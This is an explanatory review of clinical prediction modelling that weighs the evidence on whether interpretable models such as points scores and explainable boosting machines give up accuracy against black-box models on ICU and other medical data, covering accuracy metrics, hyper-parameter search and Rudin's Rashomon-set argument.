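# Do interpretable models predict less accurately than black boxes on clinical data? The evidence and the effect of hyper-parameter search

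## Clinical prediction: the data, the models and how accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will have an outcome such as death, readmission or relapse. For a long time, statisticians built these models with regression, and turned many of them into points scores that a doctor could add up at the bedside. Machine learning has since added more flexible methods, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, whose calculations no person can follow directly. Researchers disagree about whether a hospital loses accuracy by using only models that people can read. Some think it loses none, some think it loses a substantial amount, and some think most published comparisons are too flawed or too small to settle the question.

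One clinical task is to predict, from data collected on the first day in intensive care, whether a patient will die before leaving hospital (the outcome). *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies this task using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The paper's table has 30,238 rows, one per patient, and 49 columns of measurements and medical history.

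### What patient data look like

The columns hold different types of data. Age is a number, the Glasgow coma score is an ordered scale of consciousness, mechanical ventilation is yes or no, and type of admission is one of three categories. Nurses record heart rate many times a day, so Zhu and colleagues kept only the lowest and highest values from the first 24 hours.

A table with forty-nine columns is small for hospital data. Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, started with thousands of variables from two intensive-care databases, most of them empty or zero for most patients. They dropped the near-constant and very rare variables and kept at most 500 of the rest. Only a few of these help much in predicting any single outcome, and those few differ between outcomes.

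Missing values carry information too, because a laboratory value exists only if somebody ordered the test. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes 707 patient records in which every patient had a blood pressure reading but more than 99% had no homocysteine result, probably because no clinician saw a reason to order one. Sicker people get more tests. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that surgical patients whose general health anaesthetists had graded as class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthier patients in class 1. Similarly, in *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), albumin was missing for 32.1% of the people who later declined and for 51.4% of those who did not.

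An analyst can pass this information to a model with a missing indicator, an extra column that records whether the value was present. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) describes the simplest version, which replaces each missing value with a fixed one and adds the indicator. If a study compares a tree ensemble that gets the indicators with a regression that gets only filled-in averages, part of the difference between their results is due to the indicators.

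Most patients in the table survive, and many outcomes that hospitals care about are far rarer than death in intensive care. When an outcome is rare, even a good model's alarms are unreliable. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of a screening model for type 1 diabetes, which affects about 0.55% of the population. With 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the model would correctly flag about 520 of the 550 people with the disease in a population of 100,000, but it would also flag nearly 5,000 people without it, so fewer than one in ten alarms would be correct.

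Hospitals also differ in their patients, treatment protocols and coding practices, so Zhu and colleagues tested their models again on eICU, a database from many other American hospitals. Moving a model or score to another database can fail because the data it needs are missing. They could not calculate APACHE IV, an established severity score with 142 variables, on the Boston records because those records lacked the necessary admission diagnoses.

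### From points score to foundation model

The models that people apply to such a table form a rough ladder, from the most readable to the least.

The points score is at the top. Zhu and colleagues print one with 15 variables on a single card. For example, mechanical ventilation adds 9 points, metastatic cancer adds 10 and an age over 80 adds 13. A total of 50 corresponds to a 12.7% risk of death, and a total of 67 to 50%. Logistic regression works the same way with finer weights. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The plain version assumes that every input has a linear effect on the log-odds of death, so each extra year of age shifts them by the same amount.

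A straight line fits some measurements badly. Body temperature, for example, can be dangerous when it is too high or too low. In regression with curves, the analyst chooses a few inputs whose effects can follow a curve. A generalized additive model (GAM) fits a curve for each input and adds the curves up, and a reader can plot each one separately. The points card has a coarse version of such a curve for temperature. A highest temperature between 37.06 and 37.92 °C adds nothing, one just below that range adds 3 points, and one above 38.56 °C adds 5. This is why *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) draws these models as nested sets, with scoring systems inside linear models and linear models inside GAMs. A larger set can always fit the training data at least as closely as a smaller one inside it, but it doesn't necessarily predict better for new patients.

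A GAM whose terms each use a single input cannot represent a finding that matters more in one kind of patient than in another. Some GAMs therefore include terms that use two inputs, such as age and blood urea. Each of these terms is a surface, which a reader can still plot as a heat map. The best-known model of this type is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns its curves and surfaces by boosting small trees.

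Tree ensembles come below it. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the patients. Gradient boosting adds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of all its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to them. The newest type is the tabular foundation model, usually exemplified by TabPFN, which is a network pre-trained on many synthetic tables. It takes data on a set of patients with known outcomes and on a new patient, and returns a probability for the new patient's outcome, usually with no further training.

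Where "interpretable" ends on this ladder depends on what a reader wants to be able to do. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sort models by three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can carry out its whole calculation, as with a small decision tree; decomposable if each part has its own meaning, as with a regression or an EBM; and algorithmically transparent if a person can understand the procedure behind its predictions, as with a method that looks up the most similar past patients. Models can also be ordered by size. Zhu and colleagues count at most 82 coefficients for their scores, about a thousand for both an EBM and boosted trees, and about a million for a random forest. Someone who equates readability with brevity would therefore put the EBM among the black boxes. Pham and colleagues, however, credit boosted trees with a favourable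 balance of interpretability and performance. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) argues that brevity is not enough to make a model interpretable, because a short equation may still mean nothing to its reader.

A model can reasonably be called interpretable if its own form shows how each input changes the prediction. Points scores, regressions, small trees and additive models qualify, including additive models with a limited number of two-input terms. Large tree ensembles, neural networks and tabular foundation models do not, so they are classed as black boxes. This definition is a convention, and studies that use a different one will report a different accuracy gap between the two groups from the same results.

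### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A hospital can also keep the black box and explain its predictions afterwards. The usual tool is SHAP, which takes the difference between one patient's predicted risk and the average risk, and divides it among the inputs. In an example from Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues' *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. SHAP attributes the difference of five percentage points to age (+2), blood pressure (+4) and current medication (−1). LIME, another common tool, fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for inputs similar to one patient's.

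Like the points card, these breakdowns add up contributions, as *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) observes. The card's sum is the model itself, so ventilation adds 9 points for every patient. In a random forest, ventilation may account for +4 percentage points in one patient and −1 in the next, depending on the patient's other data, and a doctor can't work out from either figure what the forest would predict if the patient's blood pressure fell. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reports the standard criticism that LIME and SHAP approximate the black box only around a single case. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that SHAP values can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary.

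The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on the exact meaning of "interpretable" and "explainable", and uses the words interchangeably. The distinction matters when comparing accuracy, however. A post-hoc explanation, such as SHAP values, doesn't change a model's predictions, so a black box with one attached still counts as a black box. An interpretable model is restricted in form, which might reduce its accuracy.

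### Measuring accuracy

An example with six imaginary patients, two of whom died, shows how the common measures work. For each patient, Model B predicts half the risk that Model A predicts.

| Patient | Outcome | Risk, Model A | Risk, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | survived | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | died | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | survived | 15% | 7.5% |
| 5 | survived | 10% | 5% |
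| 6 | survived | 5% | 2.5% |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Pairing each of the two patients who died with each of the four survivors gives eight pairs. Patient 1 has a higher predicted risk than all four survivors, which gives four correct pairs. Patient 3 has a higher predicted risk than patients 4, 5 and 6 but a lower one than patient 2, which gives three more. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

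The precision-recall area scores the same ranking using precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who died, and recall is the share of all deaths that the model flagged. If the model flags only patient 1, precision is 1 and recall is one half. To catch the second death, it must flag the top three patients, and precision falls to two thirds. Averaging the precision at the two deaths gives 0.83, a common approximation to the area. A random ranking would score roughly the death rate, here 0.33, so the baseline varies with the death rate in the data.

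Zhu and colleagues report AUPRC alongside AUROC because deaths are rare in their data, and many machine-learning papers do the same. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against using AUPRC because it ignores true negatives (patients correctly classified as low-risk), varies with the prevalence of the outcome, and has no clear interpretation. They also find no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when outcomes are rare. The objection about prevalence matters most when comparing results from different hospitals. When two models are tested on the same patients, prevalence is the same for both, and AUPRC mostly shows which model ranks the highest-risk patients better.

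AUROC and precision-recall area depend only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Model B therefore scores the same as Model A on both, because halving every risk does not change the order. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian tumours. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, even a woman at extreme risk would be advised against advanced surgery, but the AUROC would not change.

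Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Two of the six patients died. Model A's risks add up to 2.0 expected deaths, which matches, but Model B's add up to only 1.0. Comparing totals is the least strict test of calibration. A stricter test is the calibration slope, which measures whether the risks are too spread out or too close together (1 is ideal). A calibration plot is stricter still. It shows, for example, whether about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of about 20% died. This requires hundreds or thousands of patients, so six are too few.

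The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number, the average squared distance between the predicted risk $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Model A scores 0.114 and Model B 0.179, while predicting the average risk of one third for everyone would score 0.222. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that the score depends heavily on the patients. Predicting the average risk for everyone scores 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that overstated every risk by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064 in one population, while perfect predictions had a median of 0.168 in another. Within one population, that ten-point overstatement raises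 the expected score by only 0.01, so models with similar Brier scores can differ in calibration enough to matter to a doctor.

Two real intensive-care scores resemble Models A and B. On the eICU patients, Zhu and colleagues' ten-variable score and SAPS II, an older points score still in use, both reached an AUROC of 0.844. But SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, in both women and men, while the new score's total was within about 3% of the actual number. The Brier score was about 0.08 for SAPS II and 0.07 for the new score.

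Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Van Calster and colleagues refitted the tumour model's risks with a two-parameter regression on local patients, which improved the calibration and necessarily left the AUROC unchanged. A calibration gap between two kinds of model may therefore mean only that nobody recalibrated one of them, whereas recalibration does not remove a gap in AUROC. Classification accuracy, the share of patients placed on the correct side of a cut-off, is the least useful measure here, because a model that predicts survival for everybody scores well when death is rare.

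### Choosing settings and testing the result

The fitting algorithm uses data from the 30,238 patients to calculate the model's parameters, such as the points on the card, the coefficients in a regression, or the split points in a tree. Before fitting, the analyst or a search program sets the hyper-parameters, such as the depth of the trees, the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, or the number of variables allowed on the card.

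Hyper-parameters cannot be chosen by how well the model fits the patients used to fit its parameters, because a more flexible setting nearly always fits those patients better. One example is the number of bins into which Zhu and colleagues' score divides each continuous measurement. The average AUROC on the training patients was 0.847 with either 5 or 100 bins. On held-out patients it was 0.840 with 5 bins and 0.828 with 100, because the finer bins had fitted chance patterns in the training sample.

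Analysts therefore divide the patients into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for choosing between settings, and a test set, used only once, for measuring the chosen model's accuracy. The test set has to be separate from the validation set because the best of thirty validation scores is partly luck and, on average, overstates how well that setting predicts. The data must also be split by patient rather than by hospital stay, or the same person can appear in more than one set. Pham and colleagues split their longitudinal records this way and filled empty cells with averages computed from the training patients alone, so that the models received no information about the test patients before the test.

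A single split wastes data and depends on who happened to land where. Five-fold cross-validation cuts the table into five groups of about 6,050 patients, fits the model on four, scores it on the fifth, and rotates until every group has served once. That gives a steadier score for each setting, but the best of those scores is again flattered by the choosing. Nested cross-validation, which Zhu and colleagues used on the Boston data, removes the flattery by running one loop inside another:

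1. Set one group of 6,050 aside as test patients.
2. Run a complete cross-validation on the other 24,190 or so for every candidate setting, and pick the best.
3. Refit with that setting on all 24,190, and score the result on the group set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other four groups in turn, and average the five test scores.

The five rounds may settle on different hyper-parameters, so the average score describes the whole modelling procedure, including the search, rather than a single finished model. This procedure takes a lot of computation, since thirty candidate settings with five folds at each level require 755 model fits. How analysts search, and for how long, affects which kind of model predicts more accurately.

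### The accuracy price

With these pieces the question can be put exactly. The accuracy price is the predictive performance that a hospital loses by using the best available interpretable model in place of the best available black box, on the same inputs and the same patients. With AUROC as the measure,

$$\text{price} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{best black box}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best interpretable}}$$

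A positive number means that readability costs something, and nothing rules out zero or a negative one.

The measured gap in accuracy between interpretable models and black boxes depends on whether a study compares the best model of each kind. On the Boston patients, OASIS, an established ten-variable points score, reached an AUROC of 0.775, while Zhu and colleagues' points scores reached 0.813 with ten variables and 0.858 with forty. A study that used OASIS as its interpretable model would therefore overstate the gap by up to 0.08, and using an untuned random forest as the black box would understate it.

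"Same inputs" means that both models may draw on the same columns. If the readable model then uses only ten of the 49 so that it fits on a card, any accuracy it loses by dropping the rest counts as accuracy lost to readability. But when the black box gets columns that the readable model was never offered, the gap is due to those extra columns. The choice of inputs visibly affects accuracy in this task, since every method that Zhu and colleagues tried, readable or not, did better with the 14 variables their algorithm had picked than with those of OASIS.

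Accuracy figures from different hospitals don't show which model is better, because the models were not tested on the same patients. SAPS II uses fixed points, but its AUROC was 0.795 on the Boston patients and 0.844 on the eICU patients because the patients and their records differed.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving through GAMs to complex ones, and measuring performance at each step. Using the same dataset throughout shows which restriction reduces accuracy. Any accuracy lost between the GAM and the points score comes from rounding, straight-line effects or dropped variables, and a hospital can recover it without giving up readability. Only a gap that remains between the best additive model and the best black box is accuracy lost to readability itself.

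## The case that interpretable models need not lose accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of the view that interpretable models usually lose almost no accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. Her claim covers structured data whose columns are meaningful on their own, such as age or a laboratory value. On such data, she wrote, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, once an analyst has prepared the inputs well. She allowed that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but she had not encountered one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

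Rudin argues that unfair comparisons explain much of the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A diagram in a 2016 funding call from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but the diagram was not based on data. Rudin asked whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

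One of Rudin's main examples is weaker evidence than it looks. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 inputs. Three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences matched its error rates on data from one Florida county. But COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that, judging by its documentation, it would probably count as interpretable if the owner published it. The example shows that a short model can match a long one, which is much easier than matching the best boosted trees.

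Rudin and five colleagues accept in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that making a model smaller almost always reduces its accuracy to some extent, particularly when the model becomes extremely small. For example, the intensive-care points scores that Rudin developed with Zhu and colleagues were more accurate with forty variables than with ten.

The meaning of "simple" is therefore central to the dispute. Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, wrote in 2001 that simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replied that Breiman was probably thinking of plain linear models and CART trees. Linear models cannot follow a curve, and CART picks its splits one at a time without optimising the whole tree. Rudin also counts GAMs and fully optimised trees as simple, and these fit data much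 better. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had made a similar point to Breiman at the time. Hoadley's scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same test sample, but Breiman called this an exception.

### From noisy outcomes to a simple model

Rudin's reason for thinking it is the rule comes from Breiman himself. He had noticed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the idea a precise form. Take a class of models $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees of depth five, and let $\hat f$ be the one with the lowest training loss $\hat L$. The Rashomon set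 contains every model in the class whose training loss is at most $\theta$ higher:

$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

If the loss is the share of patients misclassified and $\theta$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model that misclassifies at most one more patient in a hundred than the best model. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the model class that belongs to this set.

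The argument is that noisy outcomes make the Rashomon set large, that a large set probably contains a simple model, and that the analyst should therefore search for that model directly instead of training a complex one and explaining it afterwards.

An outcome is noisy in this sense if two patients with identical records can end up differently, as with death or readmission. Rudin contrasts these outcomes with image recognition, where the photograph itself determines the right answer, such as whether it contains a chair. She agrees that very complex networks dominate in image recognition.

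Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, traced how noise leads an analyst to simpler models:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of patients, and chance then flips a fifth of the outcomes. The error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance of the error per patient rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between a model's error on its training patients and its error on new ones. The researchers' bound on this gap contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among the good models and $n$ is the number of patients.
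3. The analyst notices the gap in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to the outcomes in four real data sets, cross-validation chose shallower trees.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. The researchers observed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions.

Noise also shrinks the differences between models. A model that misclassified 14% of patients before the flips misclassifies 28.4% after them, so its gap to the best model falls from 4 percentage points to 2.4. More models therefore come within any fixed margin of the best model's error rate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper from the same group, adds that this holds even if a complicated process generated the data, because the analyst still has to simplify to avoid fitting the noise.

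Noise gives analysts less reason to choose a simpler model as the number of patients grows, because the variance term is divided by $n$. A statistically simpler model may also still be hard to read. For example, an analyst can respond to noise by using shallower trees in a boosted ensemble or by raising its penalties, but the ensemble is still a black box.

### What the theorems require

A large Rashomon set is useful here only if it contains a readable model. The first theorem of Semenova and colleagues assumes that it does. Let $\mathcal F_2$ be a complex class and $\mathcal F_1$ a simpler class inside it, and suppose that at least one model in $\mathcal F_1$ has an expected loss on new patients within $\gamma$ of the best in $\mathcal F_2$. Then, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the simple model that fits the training data best satisfies

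$$T_{\text{simple}}\ \le\ E_{\text{complex}}+\gamma+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

where $T_{\text{simple}}$ is that model's training loss, $E_{\text{complex}}$ is the expected loss of the best complex model on new patients, and $b$ is the largest possible loss for one patient. A matching lower bound limits how far the training loss can flatter the simple model. With the 30,238 patients of the Boston table, $b=1$ and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. With 300 patients it is 7 points, which is too loose to be of much use.

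How likely is it that a simple model belongs to the set? The three researchers begin with an artificial case, in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random 526 of them will include a good one with a probability above 99%. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. Real readable models are not a random sample, so a further theorem replaces the sampling with conditions:

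- Every good complex model has a simple model within a small distance $\delta$ of it.
- The loss changes smoothly, so two models with similar predictions have similar losses.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models.

Under these conditions there are at least as many accurate simple models as there are separate neighbourhoods that fit inside the set.

The argument gives no guarantee if the Rashomon set is small, or if the simple class does not closely approximate the good complex models. An analyst usually can't check either condition, because the relevant set depends on patients nobody has seen yet. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect check: if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a tabular dataset, the set is probably large and the search for a readable model is worthwhile.

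The argument depends mostly on the first condition, and for readable models, accepting that condition nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion. A GAM cannot closely approximate a model in which one input reverses the effect of another, and people who believe that interpretability reduces accuracy think clinical data contain such effects. Decision trees are more flexible, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth function. But one of the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues cite bounds the error by a multiple of $N^{-1/d}$, for $N$ steps and $d$ inputs. With ten inputs, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many steps, and nobody could read a tree of that size. The mathematics makes it plausible that accurate readable models are common in noisy data, but only a search can show whether one exists for a particular dataset.

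### Searching for a points score

The search treats readability as a constraint and looks for the most accurate model that satisfies it. For a points score, Rudin sets out an optimisation problem that, with the outcome and the intercept written out, looks like this:

$$\min_{b_0,\dots,b_p}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right)+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of non-zero } b_j),\qquad s_i=b_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_j x_{ij}$$

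Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if item $j$ applies to patient $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ died and −1 if they survived, and $b_j$ is the number of points for item $j$, which must be a whole number from −10 to 10. The first part is the average loss that ordinary logistic regression minimises. The second part adds $\lambda$ for every item on the card. With $\lambda=0.01$, an item stays on the card only if it lowers the average loss by at least 0.01.

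An invented card with five items shows the calculation for a 78-year-old on a ventilator who came in as an emergency:

| Item | Points on the card | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2 | 2 |
| Metastatic cancer | 2 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Planned admission | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

If the intercept $b_0$ is −5, then $s=4-5=-1$, and the risk of death is $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 26.9%. If the patient's blood pressure dropped below 90, the total would be 5 and the risk 50%. During fitting, this patient would add 1.31 to the summed loss if she died and 0.31 if she survived, so the solver can reduce the loss by moving points towards items that are common among patients who died.

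The older way to make such a card is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients, which, according to Rudin, tends to give inaccurate models. For example, three coefficients of 0.4 all round to zero, so the log-odds for a patient with all three items are 1.2 too low. Searching directly over whole-number coefficients avoids this error, but 49 items with 21 possible values each make more than $10^{64}$ cards, too many to try one by one.

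RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, gets around this by replacing the curved loss with a set of flat planes that lie below it, which makes the problem linear and easier to solve. When the solution contains only whole numbers, the algorithm adds another plane to tighten the approximation there. When it contains a fraction, say 2.4 points for ventilation, the algorithm splits the problem into one with at most 2 points and one with at least 3. Rudin reports that RiskSLIM finds the best card, or nearly the best, within a few minutes for any number of patients and a moderate number of variables.

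Exact search also makes comparisons easier to interpret. If a rounded card predicts less accurately than boosted trees, the cause could be the rounding or the card format. Exact search finds the best possible card, so any remaining gap must come from the format or the choice of items.

### How an explainable boosting machine fits its curves

Rich Caruana, another computer scientist, and his colleagues developed larger models that a person reads by looking at plots. For a predicted risk $p$, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) has the form

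$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_{j}f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)\in\mathcal I}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve, each $f_{jk}$ is a surface over two inputs, and $\mathcal I$ is a short list of selected pairs. The fitting works as follows:

1. Set $\beta_0$ to the log-odds of the average risk, and start every curve flat at zero.
2. Calculate each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the risk that the model currently predicts.
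3. Fit a very small tree to the residuals using only the first input, and add a small fraction of its output to that input's curve.
4. Recalculate the residuals and do the same for the next input. Go round all the inputs many times, until the predictions for held-out patients stop improving.
5. Freeze the curves. Rank the pairs of inputs by how much a rough surface over each pair would reduce the remaining error, keep the best few, and boost their surfaces in the same way.
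6. Repeat the procedure on several resamples of the patients and average the results.

Suppose that 10% of all patients die, but 20% of those over 80. At the start the model predicts 10% for everyone, so the residuals of the over-80s average +0.10. The first tree for age splits near 80 and raises the curve a little above that point. The steps are small because inputs are correlated. If the first tree for age removed the whole residual, nothing would be left to attribute to a correlated input such as kidney function.

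A finished EBM may contain thousands of trees, but every tree for age depends on age alone, so those trees add up to a single step-shaped curve. Ordinary gradient boosting lets one tree split on several inputs, so its trees do not add up to one curve per input. The two methods are otherwise almost the same, and the main limitation of an EBM is that it leaves out interactions beyond its selected pairs.

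### The pneumonia model and the asthma effect

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) makes the best-known argument for reading a clinical model before using it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another team member trained a rule-learning program on the same data, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

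Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than average in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there lowered their death rate. The neural network had probably learned this pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check, or to find out what similar patterns it had learned, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with two-input terms to pneumonia data, the asthma effect appeared as a separate term, which an expert could see and remove.

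Removing the asthma effect from the model would probably lower its measured accuracy slightly, because asthmatic patients in the test set, like those in the training set, had gone to intensive care and died less often. But if the hospital used the original model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would lose the care that kept them alive, more of them would die, and the model's low risk predictions for them would become wrong. The corrected model would be more accurate under these conditions, but testing on the old records would not show this.

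Rudin describes a similar fault in a neural network for chest X-rays, which used the word "portable" in the images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She grants that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this fault too.

Her team predicted manhole fires and explosions on the New York power grid from repair tickets and cable records, some dating from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team learned far more by showing readable models to the engineers, who pointed out errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* concludes from such cases that interpretability "often begets accuracy".

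These cases are good evidence about the whole process of building a model, but they provide little evidence about whether interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes trained on the same inputs. Once engineers have found an error, they can also train boosted trees on the corrected data. A hospital could use an EBM to find faults like the asthma effect and then deploy a black box, but it could not check whether the black box had learned another fault that the EBM had not. Finding faults with an EBM also requires someone with clinical knowledge to look at the curves and recognise that one is wrong.

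### New interpretable models of 2026

If additive models lose accuracy because they leave out interactions, a more expressive interpretable model should recover some of that accuracy. Several groups built such models in 2026.

In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh, Caruana and colleagues (2026) use a black box to choose the interactions for an EBM. They first fit TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, to the table. For each row, they then hide different combinations of inputs and record which groups of inputs jointly affect the prediction. The groups recorded most often become terms in the EBM. On a collection of small regression tables, an EBM with four such terms had an average rank of 2.3 among six models for absolute error, behind TabPFN at 1.6 and ahead of XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, at 3.3.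 The team left nearly all of the EBM's settings at their defaults.

This gives Rudin's position some support, but every table had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten columns. The tables in this comparison had numerical outcomes rather than events such as death, and ranks don't show how large the differences were. Some terms can also combine three inputs, which a heat map can't display.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces surfaces with several curves for the same input. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. In the experiments, every model kept the same default settings across all 24 datasets. XGBoost beat a plain GAM on only five of the ten classification datasets, and on those five the new model closed a median of 31% of the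 gap between the two.

The same paper reports a small user study that raises doubts about how readable the EBM is. Twenty-five people answered questions about how the hour affected rentals. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% right with a curve and heat maps, and experts did no better with heat maps than novices. The study did not balance the order of the two tasks, so practice may explain part of the difference. Even so, most of these readers misread the EBM's surfaces, which are open to inspection in principle.

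Koike (2026), in *BAM*, makes the surfaces simpler. Each term is a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs, and the model adds up 15 of them. It identified diabetes in a health survey of 70,692 respondents with an AUROC of 0.824, against 0.825 for logistic regression and 0.831 for an EBM with two-input terms. The choice of model mattered more on data with strong interactions. For hourly bicycle rentals, the typical error was 100 with an EBM that had no two-input terms, 66 with Koike's model and 49 with a full EBM. Koike did not tune the other models, but trained the new model ten times in each fold and kept the run with the lowest training loss, so the comparison, if anything, favours the new model.

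Prototype networks make predictions by comparing a patient with stored cases. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) describes one that sorts each laboratory value into ranges, picks out small groups of conditions such as "moderate bilirubin and no enlarged liver", and bases its prediction on how closely the patient matches groups stored from real patients. Every model in the study got 100 tuning trials, which is fairer than most such comparisons, and was scored on the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. The network scored 0.689 on 312 patients with cirrhosis, against 0.684 for XGBoost, and 0.737 on 768 people tested for diabetes, against 0.745 for XGBoost. The network and a random forest both scored a perfect 1 on 158 people tested for kidney disease. Differences this small on so few patients could easily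 be due to chance. The paper describes cross-validation but no separate test set, so the scores may also be the best of 100 attempts on the same patients.

This network is probably not interpretable in the sense used here. For one patient with cirrhosis, the closest prototype had a similarity of 0.864, although at least three of its seven conditions did not apply to the patient, who had an enlarged liver and two blood values outside the stated ranges. The network measures similarity after another neural layer has transformed the conditions, a step that readers can't follow. However, the prototypes do reveal a problem with the data. Many include the number of days since registration, which in this public data set runs until death, transplant or the end of the study, so a doctor could not know it when making a prediction.

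*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) restricts a GAM to threshold rules that a doctor could state in a sentence. One rule for liver disease is a bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL; 58% of patients who met it had advanced disease, compared with 35% overall. When Zhao and Welsch deleted values or added noise to the inputs, their model lost less AUROC on average than its rivals across three data sets. With clean inputs, it was less accurate than XGBoost on all six classification tables, three of them medical. The most accurate interpretable model on the medical tables was an EBM. Its average AUROC over 1,000 random splits was lower than XGBoost's by 0.011 for diabetes, 0.001 for breast cancer and 0.013 for heart disease. Zhao and Welsch ran the EBM without terms that combine two inputs, so a full EBM might have come closer.

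## The case that readability has a real accuracy price

People who disagree with Rudin accept that an interpretable model sometimes matches a black box, but they don't think an analyst can count on it. Restricting a model's form makes it less accurate whenever the outcome depends on something the restriction rules out.

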